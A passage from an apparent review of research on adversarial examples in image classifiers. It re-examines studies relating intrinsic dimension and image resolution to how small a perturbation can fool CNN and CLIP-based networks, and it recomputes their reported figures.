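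For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509. Salvatore and colleagues report that it drops to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions and half-axes between 6 and 30. Their formula gives about 11 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. Using the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, which agrees with the reported figure.

A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that the 8/255 limit allows on a CIFAR-10 image. The model therefore does not predict that attacks of the usual size succeed, even when the ellipsoid spans every dimension. It also predicts little change at low dimensions, where the distance is 22.6 for d = 20 and 21.7 for d = 250. In this model, a higher dimension can bring a region closer to a random image, but the distance also depends on the region's size.

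All 18 networks classify the same CIFAR-10 images, so the LID of each image in pixel space is the same for every network. It therefore cannot explain why their robust accuracy ranges from zero to more than 70%. LID in feature space could differ between the networks, but Salvatore and colleagues did not estimate it.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues kept the pictures the same and changed the number of pixels. They scaled down three collections of large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side:

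- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten image generators, and the network has to name the generator.

For each collection and size, they trained four kinds of network with no defence or one of three defences, for a total of 192 networks. Three kinds were convolutional, and the fourth, CLIP+MLP, was a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder.

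They first tested whether real image classes are spread out enough for Shafahi and colleagues' concentration bound to apply. They fitted a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where n is the number of colour values per image. A larger λ means the class takes up a smaller share of the space. The average λ for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96 pixels, and λ also rose with resolution in the other two collections.

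The bound gives no information unless the attack's mean squared change per colour value exceeds roughly λ/π. For VegSeed at 32 pixels, this threshold is 0.25, or a typical change of half the full brightness range. Typical attacks in the experiments needed a mean squared change of $10^{-4}$ or less, which is thousands of times too small for the bound to be informative.

The rise in λ is probably somewhat overstated. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 colour values, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had about 30,000 images of each kind of seed, made by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering 300 originals. With so few images per dimension, the box is too thin in many directions. A standard result on random covariance matrices implies that this would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels and 0.03 at 32 pixels if the images were independent. They are not, so the true error may be larger.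 But the bound is already far from informative at 32 pixels, where this error is small.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked every network, looking for the smallest change that made it misclassify each image. Their main measure is the mean squared error per colour value enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this error fell about sixfold on Food-30 and more than twentyfold on ResynthDB as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the input dimension rises.

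This conclusion depends on the unit of measurement. An image with 400 pixels a side has about 39 times as many colour values as one with 64, so the Euclidean length of the perturbation shrinks only if the mean squared error per value falls more than 39-fold. The table gives lengths calculated from the reported errors.

| Network and images | Fall in error per value | Length at 64 pixels | Length at 400 pixels |
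|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MLP, VegSeed | 10-fold | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, Food-30 | 6-fold | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| MobileNet, Food-30 | 28-fold | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| MobileNet, ResynthDB | 92-fold | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, ResynthDB | 132-fold | 0.29 | 0.16 |

For CLIP+MLP on VegSeed, the error per value fell from $1.74\times10^{-6}$ to $1.73\times10^{-7}$, but the total length about doubled. The total length fell only for some networks, such as the undefended MobileNet and ResNet-50 on ResynthDB. So, measured by total length, higher resolution often makes a network harder to fool.

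The relative perturbation δ is the better measure for comparison with the LID theorem. When two images are enlarged with their content unchanged, the distance between them grows in proportion to the square root of the number of colour values, or 6.25-fold from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Relative to the distances between images, the perturbation for CLIP+MLP on VegSeed therefore shrank to about a third. The LID theorem predicts such a change only if LID rises with resolution, roughly threefold in this case. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not estimate LID at any resolution.

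The CLIP networks provide a clue about the cause. They resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so the network's input dimension is the same in all four conditions, but the detail in the picture and the patterns an attacker can create differ. An attacker with a 64-pixel image can produce only coarse changes after the enlargement, while an attacker with a 400-pixel image can also produce fine ones. If the network is especially sensitive to fine patterns, higher resolution helps the attacker.

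Some of these perturbations are too small to matter in practice. A mean squared error of $1.73\times10^{-7}$ corresponds to a typical change of about a tenth of one brightness level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the attacked picture would probably erase most of the perturbation.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured attacks that aim for a particular class, which are closer to the LID theorem's setting, where the attacker chooses a target. On VegSeed, averaged over all target classes, these attacks needed 3.8 times the squared error of attacks that accept any wrong label when images were 64 pixels, and 2.3 times when they were 400 pixels. The corresponding ratio of perturbation lengths fell from about 2 to 1.5. For the hardest target class, the squared error ratio fell from 6.3 to 3.2. On ResynthDB, however, the average squared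 error ratio rose from 3.5 at 64 pixels to 3.9 at 400.

They prove that the relative increase in perturbation size from choosing the target class vanishes as the dimension grows, provided that every class region fills at least a fixed share of the cube. The proof uses the same concentration argument as Shafahi and colleagues' bound and requires the density of each class to stay bounded. Their own measurements of λ show that image classes violate this condition, so the theorem does not explain the narrower gap on VegSeed, although it predicts the same trend.

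### Feature dimension and robustness

*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) describes earlier work by Ansuini and colleagues on the dimension of activations in image classifiers. The dimension usually peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output, and networks with a lower dimension in the final layer had higher test accuracy. Accuracy on clean images is a different property from robustness. Two standard networks examined by Salvatore and colleagues had a robust accuracy of zero, although one correctly labelled 94.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and the other 76.5% of clean ImageNet images.

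Razmjoo and colleagues measured the dimension of loss gradients. The loss measures how wrong a network's output is, and its gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce it. They computed these gradients mostly for the last layer, and expected them to have a lower dimension for attacked images than for clean ones. They reasoned that an attack pushes an image into a narrow, steep part of the loss surface, where the gradients can point in fewer directions. In a simulation with SVHN images, the gradient dimension of a clean batch was consistently different from that of four attacked batches.

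This hypothesis does not contradict Ma and colleagues, who found a higher dimension for attacked images, because the two groups measured different objects. For a final layer that multiplies the features by a weight matrix, the gradient is

$$(p-y)\,\varphi^{\mathsf T},$$

where φ is the feature vector, p the vector of class probabilities, and y the correct answer, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient depends on the network's error as well as on the features, so its dimension can fall while that of the features rises.

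Razmjoo and colleagues also misdescribe the theorem by Amsaleg and colleagues, which concerns the order of a point's neighbours and does not involve labels. They present it as a proof that, for k-NN classifiers, the perturbation needed to flip a label is inversely proportional to intrinsic dimension.

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares 48 small MNIST networks by how far attacks displace their features and how often an attacked image stays close to its clean version. It does not estimate the dimension of the features.

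None of these studies compares the LID of clean images with the smallest perturbation that fools a trained network on each of them. The experiments by Ma and colleagues came close, because they included LID estimates for clean images in every layer and an attack that searches for small perturbations. One could test the conjecture by ranking clean images by LID in the last hidden layer and checking whether smaller perturbations fool the network on those with higher LID. Furon's LID estimates vary widely between images in the same collection, so there would be enough variation for this comparison.

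A correlation between LID and adversarial vulnerability would not settle whether LID itself affects vulnerability. An image close to the boundary between two classes is easy to fool whatever its LID, and its neighbours are more likely to come from both classes, which affects the LID estimate. A study would therefore have to compare images at a similar distance from the output layer's boundary and account for how strongly the network amplifies small input changes around each image.
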